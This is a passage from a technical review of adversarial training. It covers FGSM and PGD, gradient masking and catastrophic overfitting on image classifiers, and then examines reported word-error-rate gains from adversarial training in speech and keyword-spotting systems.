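Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Nearly tripling the number of steps lowered accuracy by only about four more points. They also ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points, and the runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They based the conjecture on the networks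 they tried and did not prove it.

The drawback of PGD-7 is that it takes more computation. If training uses only perturbed inputs, PGD-7 needs eight forward and backward passes per mini-batch, four times as many as FGSM, which needs two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured nearly the same ratio in training time on CIFAR-10, where one pass through the training data took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 with PGD-7.

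### How a full step can miss the harm

An input with a single value is enough to show the problem. Suppose ε is 1 and the loss at perturbation δ is

L(δ) = 0.1 × exp(12δ(1 − δ)),

where exp(z) means e to the power z. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.10 and its slope is 1.2, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.30 there, but the actual loss is 0.10, the same as at the start. Half a step would have reached a loss of 2.01. In terms of probability, the network gives the correct label about 90% at both ends of the step and only 13% in the middle.

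PGD with a step size of 0.2 moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The slope is negative at 0.6, so PGD steps back to 0.4 and keeps alternating between those two points. The loss at both is 1.78, close to the peak. In FGSM training, the loss on this input would be 0.10 with and without the perturbation, so there would be almost nothing for the weight update to correct.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a network's local gradient no longer helps find harmful perturbations, although they still exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) argued that one-step training can cause this. The loss on FGSM examples can be low because the network resists every perturbation within the allowed range, or because the loss curves so sharply near the data that FGSM picks weak perturbations, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

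Kurakin and colleagues trained the final version of their 2016 ImageNet network with a variant of FGSM that takes one sign step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under that one-step attack, at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 77.6%. When the same attack was split into 20 small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. They thought the network would still resist transfer attacks, since multi-step perturbations seldom carried over from one network to another.

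Tramèr and colleagues found that this network's gradients had become misleading. They compared the one-step perturbation with a multi-step one by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and only 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient pointed in unhelpful directions but had not vanished, since on average it was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10).

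Two attacks that take little compute confirmed the masking. The one-step attack computed on the network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, but the same kind of perturbation computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a strong sign of masking. Tramèr and colleagues then used half of ε for a random step, to get away from the sharply curved region, and the other half for a gradient step. The error rate rose to 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% they got from two gradient steps. At the original image, a random direction helped the attacker more than the network's own gradient. In the one-value example, a random start at −0.5 followed by a full step lands exactly on the peak.

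One remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss. The worst error rate over 20 transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while error on unperturbed images rose by roughly two percentage points. White-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before.

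### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting can happen suddenly. Wong and colleagues, who named it, found that a network could train well with FGSM for many passes through the data (epochs) and then lose nearly all its resistance to PGD within one. This happens even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack, not just to the images.

Researchers compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) and tested each network with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

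| Training perturbation | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from zero, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
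| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

A random start made FGSM training look almost as good as PGD training in a fraction of the time. Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because the training examples then cover the whole box of allowed perturbations, whereas plain FGSM produces examples only at the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation and rejected it. They trained with ten-step PGD but pushed every final perturbation to a corner of the box, and the network was as robust as with normal PGD (50.6% against 50.5%). They found that a random start mainly shortens the perturbation, because clipping often cuts off part of the step. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with random starts. Shorter steps keep the linear approximation more accurate. In the one-value example, shortening the step from 1 to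 0.875 raises the resulting loss from 0.10 to 0.37. Even with a random start, training still fails at larger ε. Random starts extended the range in which training worked from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

During the collapse, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Over the same epoch, the loss went from nearly linear to highly curved. This showed up in gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in the box around it, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The same collapse happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies small noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

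Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, which removes most of FGSM's speed advantage over PGD-7. The penalty isn't always needed, since plain FGSM training stayed stable on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255.

### Recent work on causes and remedies

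By 2026 there were more than twenty fast methods, tested under conditions too different to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented them with the same networks, training schedule and data, and trained each three times. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

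| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET, a one-step method that removes label information | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on separate validation images, so they could discard versions from after a collapse. The large spread for random starts suggests that they are unreliable. But the best one-step methods now come within about half a point of PGD in well under half the time. *SORA* (2026) describes another family of remedies, which adjust the attack step size during training.

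In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) investigated why training doesn't correct the collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 mini-batches, together with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% or more of its robustness. The weights had drifted in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training did not reverse the drift.

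Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. He combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none of the four runs with them did, and those four averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The resets also don't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

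Other recent studies describe what the network learns instead of robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a particular trigger pattern. This fits well with label leaking, where the FGSM pattern reveals the correct label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, which explains why the training loss allows the change.

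Starting from a trained network may reduce the risk. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of objects, FGSM training from scratch at ε = 8 left almost no resistance to PGD, while fine-tuning at the same ε remained stable. Fine-tuning only the network's bias terms (constants added inside each layer) avoided collapse at every ε below 24, and training small added modules called adapters avoided it at every ε below 16. These results are encouraging for adversarial fine-tuning of speech recognisers, but fine-tuning that changes all the weights carries a greater risk of collapse.

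### A guarantee covers one shape and one size

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem covers only the perturbations inside the box, which limits the L-infinity norm of δ, the size of the largest single change. An attacker may instead limit the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, so that the allowed perturbations form a ball.

In many dimensions, the L∞ box and the L2 ball differ enormously. An FGSM perturbation of n values has an L2 length of ε√n. For one second of 16 kHz audio at ε = 0.002, that is 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.25. A ball of this radius contains the entire box, but it also contains a perturbation that changes one sample by 0.25, which is 126 times ε. It also contains a 10-millisecond burst that moves each of 160 samples by 0.02, ten times the training limit. This burst has the same L2 length as the FGSM perturbation, and therefore the same signal-to-noise ratio over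 the whole second. A ball small enough to fit inside the box would have a radius of only 0.002.

The same applies to features. With Sun and colleagues' 440 features and ε = 0.3, the FGSM perturbation has a length of 6.3. An attacker who concentrated all of that in one of the 11 frames could move each of the frame's 40 features by about 1.0, more than three times the limit of 0.3.

Robustness can still extend somewhat beyond the training box. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with PGD in the box, and it stayed fairly accurate against fairly large L2 attacks. But its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised ε just past the training value of 0.3. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* concludes that PGD training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. In speaker recognition, Jati and colleagues likewise found that PGD training helped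 greatly against three L-infinity attacks but did poorly against an L2 attack.

### What carries over to speech

The image results apply most directly to frame-labelling networks like that of Sun and colleagues. They trained on both original and perturbed inputs, but this does not reliably prevent gradient masking, which Kurakin and colleagues found in a network trained on a similar mix. Kürzinger and colleagues used far fewer adversarial mini-batches, which puts less pressure on the network to weaken the attack but also to resist it.

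Recording length may affect the accuracy of FGSM's linear approximation less than the size of the step suggests. At a fixed ε, the Euclidean norm of the FGSM step is √10, or about 3.2, times as large for ten seconds of audio as for one second. The approximation error grows roughly with the square of that norm, so it increases about tenfold. If each part of the recording affected the loss independently, the predicted rise in the loss would also grow tenfold, so the relative error would stay the same. Recurrent and attention-based recognisers break this independence, because a change in one part of the recording can alter how the network processes sound elsewhere.

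Losses computed over a whole transcript add another source of curvature. Under CTC, a perturbation that makes one alignment of the transcript less likely can have almost no effect on another. FGSM chooses all its signs from the gradient at the unperturbed recording, so it can't adjust when a different alignment becomes the most likely partway through the step. PGD can adjust because it recomputes the gradient after each of its smaller steps.

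The most direct evidence comes from Carlini and Wagner's single-step test on DeepSpeech. The loss for the target phrase levelled off along the FGSM direction. Along the direction of a known adversarial example, it fell more slowly at first but eventually reached the target. DeepSpeech had no adversarial training, so training of that kind did not cause this curvature. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linear explanation doesn't hold for audio, which is a strong claim to base on targeted attacks against one recogniser. Their success with untargeted FGSM is more relevant to FGSM training, which also uses untargeted perturbations. Even there, optimisation achieved the same result with less distortion.

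*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that FGSM training with a large ε made a speaker recognition system work better on attacked speech than on unperturbed speech, which may be a warning sign of collapse. A few steps of PGD may not be enough to tell whether such a system has collapsed. In Pan's image experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

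A team that only wants a lower word error rate may see no damage from a collapse, because the perturbations become nearly harmless and training continues much as it would on ordinary data. Pan's network became more accurate on unperturbed images as it collapsed. If speech recognisers behave the same way, choosing the version with the lowest word error rate on ordinary speech could favour one that has lost its resistance to attack.

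## Experiments on ordinary and noisy speech: what happened to word error rates

FGSM training has lowered error rates in several experiments without attacks on the recogniser. Most of the gains are modest, and the largest appear when the training set is small or the test recordings differ sharply from it. The gradient's contribution is less clear because few of the experiments include a control that differs only in the perturbation.

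### Aurora-4

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on Aurora-4, a set of recordings of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The training set has 7,138 sentences from 83 speakers, recorded with two different microphones. Some recordings are noise-free, and the others contain one of six kinds of noise at an SNR of 10 to 20 dB. The baseline network trained on this mixture too, so any improvement from FGSM was beyond what ordinary noise augmentation achieved.

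With ε = 0.3, the WERs on the four test sets were as follows.

| Test set | Sentences | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 330 | 3.21% | 3.51% | +9.4% |
| Noisy | 1,980 | 6.08% | 5.84% | −3.9% |
| Noise-free, channel distortion | 330 | 6.41% | 5.79% | −9.7% |
| Noisy, channel distortion | 1,980 | 18.11% | 14.75% | −18.6% |
| Average | 4,620 | 11.05% | 9.49% | −14.1% |

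Channel distortion here means the effect of the second microphone. The set with both noise and channel distortion had by far the highest error rate to begin with, and it accounts for 92% of the fall in the average. The error rate on the set with only noise fell by just a quarter of a percentage point. The average counts every sentence equally, so the two noisy sets make up six sevenths of it. If each of the four sets had the same weight, the average would drop from 8.45% to 7.47%, a relative reduction of 11.6% instead of 14.1%.

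The rise on noise-free speech is small. If a test sentence has 16 words on average, the rise is about 16 extra errors in 5,300 words. Sun and colleagues give one result per system, with no repeated runs, so this could be chance. But the noise-free WER also rose, from 2.86% to 3.08%, when they added FGSM examples to a different training method, which makes a real increase somewhat more likely. Either way, FGSM training would not have helped a recogniser used only in quiet rooms with a familiar microphone.

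Sun and colleagues also tried dropout, a common method that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. It gave only very small gains. This is some evidence that FGSM training did more than any regulariser would have done for an overfitting network, though testing one regulariser can't settle the question.

### CHiME-4

The second collection, CHiME-4, contains speech recorded on a tablet in four noisy places, plus simulated noisy speech made by adding noise from those places to *Wall Street Journal* recordings. The training set has 1,600 real sentences from four speakers and 7,138 simulated ones. The test set has 330 real and 330 simulated sentences for each place. Sun and colleagues used ε = 0.1.

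| Place | Real: ordinary | Real: FGSM | Simulated: ordinary | Simulated: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 43.95% | 41.00% | 20.25% | 19.65% |
| Café | 33.64% | 31.34% | 30.69% | 29.29% |
| Pedestrian area | 25.95% | 24.74% | 26.62% | 24.75% |
| Street | 18.68% | 18.23% | 28.74% | 26.95% |
| Average | 30.55% | 28.82% | 26.57% | 25.16% |

WER fell in all eight conditions, and average WER fell by 5.7% relative on the real recordings and 5.3% on the simulated ones. The real recordings are the more valuable test because simulation can be misleading. The bus is the easiest place in the simulated data but the hardest in the real data. The similar improvement on both sets is therefore reassuring, though the FGSM-trained system still had an average WER above 25% on each.

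It is unclear why the gain on CHiME-4 was less than half that on Aurora-4. One plausible reason is that fMLLR speaker adaptation also removes some of the constant colouring that a microphone adds, and the improvement on Aurora-4 was largest where the microphone differed. Another is that the training set already contained real recordings from the same four kinds of place as the test set. Sun and colleagues didn't test unadapted features on CHiME-4, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

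### Choosing epsilon

For each collection, Sun and colleagues tried a range of ε values on separate development recordings and then used the best one on the test sets, so ε was not fitted to the test data. They chose the Aurora-4 value on 330 development sentences in which the readers spoke the punctuation marks aloud, using a language model with a 20,000-word vocabulary. The value still worked in the test, which used a different language model with a 5,000-word vocabulary and no spoken punctuation.

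On CHiME-4, adversarial training gave a consistent gain on both real and simulated development recordings as long as ε stayed below 0.25. A recogniser therefore doesn't need a finely tuned ε to benefit, but too large a value can erase the gain. The Aurora-4 setting of 0.3 can't be compared directly with this limit because the two values are in different units, so ε has to be tuned again whenever the features change.

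### What the 23% is made of

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract a 23% relative reduction in word error rate on Aurora-4. They combined FGSM with teacher-student training to get this result, and the teacher-student training accounts for about half of the reduction.

In teacher-student training, a teacher network learns from noise-free recordings. A student network then trains on noisy versions of the same sentences, learning both to predict the correct label and to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the noise-free version. Sun and colleagues gave these two goals equal weight. The method requires every training sentence in both noise-free and noisy form. Aurora-4 has such pairs, but most speech recorded in real noise has no noise-free version.

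The experiments compared three student networks. The first trained without added perturbations, and the second also trained on FGSM examples. The third used perturbations of the same size, 0.3, but with random signs instead of the gradient signs.

| Test set | Student only | Student + FGSM | Student + random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 2.86% | 3.08% | 3.62% |
| Noisy | 5.49% | 5.42% | 5.69% |
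| Noise-free, channel distortion | 5.25% | 4.89% | 5.60% |
| Noisy, channel distortion | 15.80% | 13.09% | 14.89% |
| Average | 9.70% | 8.50% | 9.48% |

Teacher-student training alone lowered the average WER from 11.05% to 9.70%, a relative reduction of 12.2%. Adding FGSM examples lowered it by another 1.20 points to 8.50%, a further relative reduction of 12.4%. Together, the two methods produced the 23% relative reduction. Sun and colleagues call the two improvements additive. If they were strictly additive, the separate gains of 1.35 and 1.56 points would have brought the WER to 8.14%, so the methods overlap a little, but most of the FGSM gain remained when they were combined.

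#### The random-sign control

The random-sign network was trained on the same number of perturbed examples as the FGSM network, with every feature moved by the same amount. Its average WER fell by only 0.22 points, compared with 1.20 for the FGSM network. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered, since additional training examples and small noise on the features cannot explain most of the gain.

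Random signs raised the word error rate on three of the four test sets and lowered it only on noisy speech with channel distortion, by 0.91 points compared with 2.71 for FGSM. That set was the hardest and accounted for nearly all of FGSM's improvement. Random signs achieved about a third of FGSM's gain on it without using any gradient.

Sun and colleagues ran the random-sign control only on top of teacher-student training, so there is no random-sign result to compare with the 14.1% reduction from FGSM alone. They also used the ε they had tuned for FGSM, although a different size might have worked better for random noise. A larger one doesn't look promising, since 0.3 already made recognition of noise-free speech worse, but a smaller one might have avoided that damage. Random signs are also a poor imitation of real noise, which affects neighbouring frequency bands and frames together, so the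 control doesn't show whether a wider choice of recorded noises would have worked as well as FGSM.

### TED talks and a missing control

Kürzinger and colleagues trained their CTC and attention recogniser on TED-LIUM v2, more than 200 hours of recorded talks. They tested it on the ordinary test set, an attacked version, and two versions with white noise, one faint (30 dB) and one clearly noticeable (5 dB). They compared it with a published model from ESPnet, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. The table gives the WERs for transcripts produced using both the CTC and attention outputs, without a separate language model.

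| Test audio | Published baseline | Trained on attention perturbations | Trained on mixed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| White noise, 30 dB | 21.3% | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| White noise, 5 dB | 68.3% | 65.0% | 65.8% |

Kürzinger and colleagues report that the word error rate fell by 1.8 points, from 18.3% to 16.5%, but only the 18.3% was measured with a language model. The improvement is 2.1 points when neither measurement uses the language model and 1.7 points (18.3% to 16.6%) when both do. The mismatch hardly changes the gain, which is around 10% relative in each case.

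The white-noise results show little sign that adversarial training made the model more resistant to noise. Faint noise raised WER by 2.7 points for the baseline and 2.2 points for the model trained on mixed perturbations. Strong noise raised it by 49.7 and 49.3 points, respectively. The model trained on mixed perturbations had a lower WER to start with and kept roughly the same lead. On Aurora-4, by contrast, the improvement was concentrated in the hardest condition.

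A larger problem is that the two models also differ in size. The ESPnet baseline has four encoder layers with 1,024 units each and about 50 million parameters, while Kürzinger and colleagues' model has two encoder layers with 512 units each and about 14 million parameters. They didn't report results for the smaller model trained without adversarial examples, which would isolate the effect of adversarial training. A smaller network can do better than a larger one on a limited training set because it overfits less, so the change in size might account for some or all of the gain. It might also have hurt accuracy, in which case the effect of adversarial training is larger than it looks.

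Another paper from the same Munich group suggests that the baseline was weak. In *Regularized Forward-Backward Decoder for Attention Models*, Watzel, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) trained attention-based recognisers on TED-LIUM v2 with ESPnet and no adversarial examples. Using the attention output alone, their ordinary models had WERs of 17.3% with letters as output units and 18.0% with parts of words. In Kürzinger and colleagues' tests, also with the attention output alone, the published baseline had a WER of 22.8% and the adversarially trained models 19.6% and 19.8%. This isn't a matched control either, since Watzel and colleagues used layers of 1,024 units, a different set of tokens and a different rule for when to stop training. But ordinary training beat the baseline by about five points, so the adversarially trained models' smaller gain over it is weak evidence that the adversarial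 examples helped.

Kürzinger and colleagues left out data augmentation to make the effect of adversarial training easier to see. Augmentation can make a much larger difference on this corpus. *Focus on the present* (2020) gives a test WER of 8.1% for a baseline with two standard kinds of augmentation, about half the 16.5% of the best adversarially trained model. The baseline used speed perturbation, which plays recordings slightly faster or slower, and SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the features. It also had a larger network, with 12 encoder blocks, so augmentation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, error rates in the TED experiment were far higher than those other systems reached in the same year.

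### Gains shrink as the training data grow

Sun and colleagues (2019) observed that adversarial training improved attention-based Mandarin recognisers less as the training set grew and covered more kinds of environment. They measured character error rate, the usual choice for Mandarin because it is written without spaces between words. On AISHELL-1, the smaller of two collections, the error rate fell by 18.4% relative on a noisy test set and by 16.7% on a clean one. On the larger AISHELL-2, the relative reductions were between 7.0% and 12.2%, depending on the test set.

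This is expected if adversarial training works partly by reducing overfitting in general, as Kurakin and colleagues proposed for images. The similar gains on noisy and clean speech also fit this explanation, since a method that specifically improved noise resistance should have helped much more on the noisy set. The Aurora-4 results fit less well, because recognition of noise-free speech got slightly worse. The two experiments differ in language, architecture and training data, so there may be no single explanation for both.

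Sun and colleagues tested two techniques, FGSM and local distributional smoothness, also known as virtual adversarial training. The second looks for the small perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, regardless of the correct label, and penalises that change. Their headline figures cover both techniques, so either could have produced the largest reductions.

### Keyword spotting

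The largest relative gain is in keyword spotting, a simpler task than transcription. A keyword spotter listens continuously for a set phrase, such as the one that wakes a smart speaker. It can miss the phrase (a false rejection) or react when nobody has said it (a false alarm). A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases false rejections, so researchers fix the false alarm rate and compare false rejections.

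Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Improving End-to-end Attention-based Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, used FGSM to make adversarial examples from a fully trained keyword spotter, then retrained the spotter with those examples added. At one false alarm per hour, false rejections on recordings from a smart speaker fell by 45.6% relative. This figure isn't comparable to a reduction in WER, because the system makes a single yes-or-no decision about a known phrase, and a small shift in its scores can move many borderline cases across the threshold. The procedure also differs from the 2018 training loop, which recomputes the perturbations as the network changes.

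*Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reported smaller gains over a stronger baseline. The study used eight-step PGD instead of FGSM. It trained models on American speakers saying four phrases, including "volume up" and "play music", and tested them on speakers with five other accents, with background noise added. The best system trained without adversarial examples already used noise augmentation and SpecAugment. Adding adversarial examples lowered its false rejection rate from 6.28% to 6.20% in light noise (20 dB), a relative reduction of 1.3%, and from 11.98% to 10.04% in heavier noise (10 dB), a relative reduction of 16.2%. These rates are for a threshold that accepts 1% of recordings without the phrase. As on Aurora-4, the improvement was larger in the harder condition.

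Wang and colleagues then gave the network's batch normalisation separate averages for original and perturbed recordings, and used only the averages for originals at test time. This reduced false rejections to 5.77% and 8.59%. When they also kept separate averages for each kind of ordinary augmentation, the rates fell to 4.98% and 7.15%, which is the result behind their headline improvement of 40%. They report no system with separate averages for noise and SpecAugment but without PGD, so part of that improvement may have nothing to do with adversarial examples.

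The best perturbation strength, ε, was 0.2 on the researchers' own recordings and 0.1 on Google's public collection of short spoken commands. A version that trained on several strengths at once, each with its own averages, did worse than plain adversarial training, with 7.47% false rejections in light noise and 10.48% in heavier noise. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended varying ε so that a network would resist attacks of different sizes, but doing so doesn't seem to help accuracy when there is no attacker, at least in this form.

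### A comparison from birdsong

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) tests training with one-step perturbations on birdsong rather than speech, using training and test recordings that differ greatly. The researchers trained networks on recordings that mostly feature one bird close up, then tested them on recordings from stationary microphones at seven sites, where many species sing at once over wind and other noise.

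The researchers applied an FGSM step to log-mel features rescaled to a standard deviation of one. On a separate development site, values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 worked about equally well for one of their two networks, and they chose 0.1. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. Averaged over the seven sites, it rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other, a relative gain of up to 10.5%. The networks trained without FGSM had the same augmentation, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from augmentation.

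The improvement varied by site. At a site with much background noise and many overlapping calls, the better network went from 0.25 to 0.32, but at the site where it already scored 0.68, it didn't improve. This resembles the Aurora-4 pattern. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each site's recordings were from the training data. Sites with a larger distance tended to gain more, but with only seven sites, the rank correlation of 0.43 is too weak to rely on. Besides the FGSM step, their method penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed recording, and perturbs the weights as well as the input. They didn't measure how much each part contributed.

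### Modern augmentation and pretrained models

Recognisers are now commonly pretrained on a large amount of speech, then fine-tuned with SpecAugment or similar augmentation. Two studies from 2023 tested adversarial training with this setup, and both changed the method considerably.

#### GPAT: a network that makes the perturbations

In *General-purpose Adversarial Training for Enhanced Automatic Speech Recognition Model Generalization*, Kim, Shim and Chang (2023) replaced the gradient-sign formula with a small second network, the converter, which takes the features of a recording and outputs a changed version. The recogniser is trained to lower its loss on both versions, while the converter is trained to raise the recogniser's loss on the changed one. The converter's objective also includes a penalty of 1,000 times the mean squared difference between the two versions, to keep it from destroying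 the speech. The converter is not needed after training.

This method, called general-purpose adversarial training (GPAT), has no ε. Unlike FGSM, the converter can make large changes in some places and almost none in others, as long as the penalty stays low. It also learns from one recording to the next, while FGSM starts over with each one.

Kim and colleagues tested GPAT on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks with an easier and a harder test set. They trained two attention-based models, Transformer and Conformer, from scratch with SpecAugment and speed perturbation, and fine-tuned the other models, which were pretrained, on transcribed speech. The last column compares the total over the two test sets and the two matching development sets.

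| Model | Transcribed speech | WER before (easier / harder) | WER with GPAT | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 hours | 11.3 / 25.3% | 9.9 / 23.4% | 8.4% |
| Transformer | 960 hours | 5.0 / 10.9% | 4.7 / 10.6% | 3.4% |
| Conformer | 100 hours | 8.6 / 22.0% | 8.1 / 20.8% | 5.6% |
| Conformer | 960 hours | 2.3 / 5.2% | 2.2 / 5.0% | 5.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 100 hours | 6.1 / 13.3% | 5.3 / 12.4% | 7.7% |
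| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 hours | 3.4 / 8.5% | 3.1 / 8.2% | 6.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 960 hours | 2.2 / 4.5% | 2.0 / 4.4% | 4.5% |
| data2vec Base | 100 hours | 4.2 / 9.7% | 4.1 / 9.3% | 3.6% |

Kim and colleagues report 9.8% for the first row, but calculating it from their own WERs gives 8.4%. Every model improved, so some form of adversarial training can still help alongside SpecAugment and pretraining. But many of the gains are only 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is close to the smallest difference that single runs can establish. The paper gives the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Base on the easier test set after GPAT as 3.21% in one place and 3.1% in another.

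Kim and colleagues didn't test FGSM. The closest method they tested was virtual adversarial training, which computes its perturbation from a gradient and gives it a fixed size. On wav2vec 2.0 Base with 100 hours of transcribed speech, adding it to SpecAugment lowered the total WER by about 2.3%, compared with 7.7% for GPAT. Virtual adversarial training also increased training time from 11.8 to 28.6 hours.

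One control experiment casts doubt on even that small gain. When the researchers trained the converter with only the penalty and no incentive to raise the loss, its output became identical to its input within a few passes through the data. The recogniser was then training on each recording plus an unchanged copy, and its WER still fell by 3.1%. So virtual adversarial training did no better than almost unaltered copies, and roughly two fifths of GPAT's gain may have come from the extra training rather than the perturbations. Without the penalty, GPAT made the WER worse by 3.3%.

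#### WAPAT, and a direct test of the 2018 method

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, applied the perturbation deeper in the recogniser. They used SpeechLM, a pretrained model whose first part turns audio into an internal representation of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Their method, WAPAT, keeps that part fixed and perturbs its output, changing each value by at most 0.01.

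Like FGSM, WAPAT takes a single step, but it starts at a random point within the limit, and the published pseudocode adds the gradient itself instead of its sign. WAPAT also makes an altered copy of each recording, for example with added noise, echo or a different pitch. The gradient comes from two terms, one that raises the CTC loss, as FGSM would, and one that favours perturbations under which the recogniser gives similar predictions for the original and the altered copy. Qi and colleagues expected this to produce perturbations that depend less on the accidental details of one recording.

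They fine-tuned SpeechLM on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on LibriSpeech and eight other collections, including parliamentary speeches, meetings, company earnings calls and CHiME-4. The methods they compared included their version of Sun and colleagues' 2018 training method, which has rarely been tested on a large pretrained model. It barely changed WER on LibriSpeech, which went from 3.34% to 3.36% on the easier test set and from 7.38% to 7.36% on the harder one.

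The results on the other collections are less certain because the averages Qi and colleagues report do not match their separate figures. They give an average WER of 36.24% for the 2018 method, but its eight separate WERs average 35.00%. For SpecAugment they give 36.19%, but the separate figures average 35.03%. Their average for ordinary fine-tuning, 36.47%, cannot be checked because the table has no separate figures for it. The 2018 method and SpecAugment are almost level on either set of averages.

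On CHiME-4, the 2018 method had a WER of 46.1% and SpecAugment 45.5%. Ordinary augmentation with the same alterations that WAPAT uses for its copies reached 35.7%, and WAPAT itself 32.7%. For a model fine-tuned on audiobooks, exposure to actual noise and echo lowered WER by about ten points, which gradient-based perturbations alone did not match. Perturbing the phoneme representation without the altered copies gave an average WER of 35.18% over the eight collections, higher than the 34.18% for ordinary augmentation (34.00% by the separate figures). Combining the two in WAPAT gave the best average, 32.58%.

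This test may underestimate Sun and colleagues' method. Qi and colleagues describe their version as perturbing the waveform, whereas the original perturbed features, and they don't state which ε they used for it. A badly chosen ε could make the method look useless. WAPAT's own average word error rate rose from 32.58% at ε = 0.01 to 34.42% at ε = 0.005 and 33.24% at ε = 0.015. Because those figures come from the same eight collections as the main result, WAPAT's reported error rate is also likely to be slightly too low.

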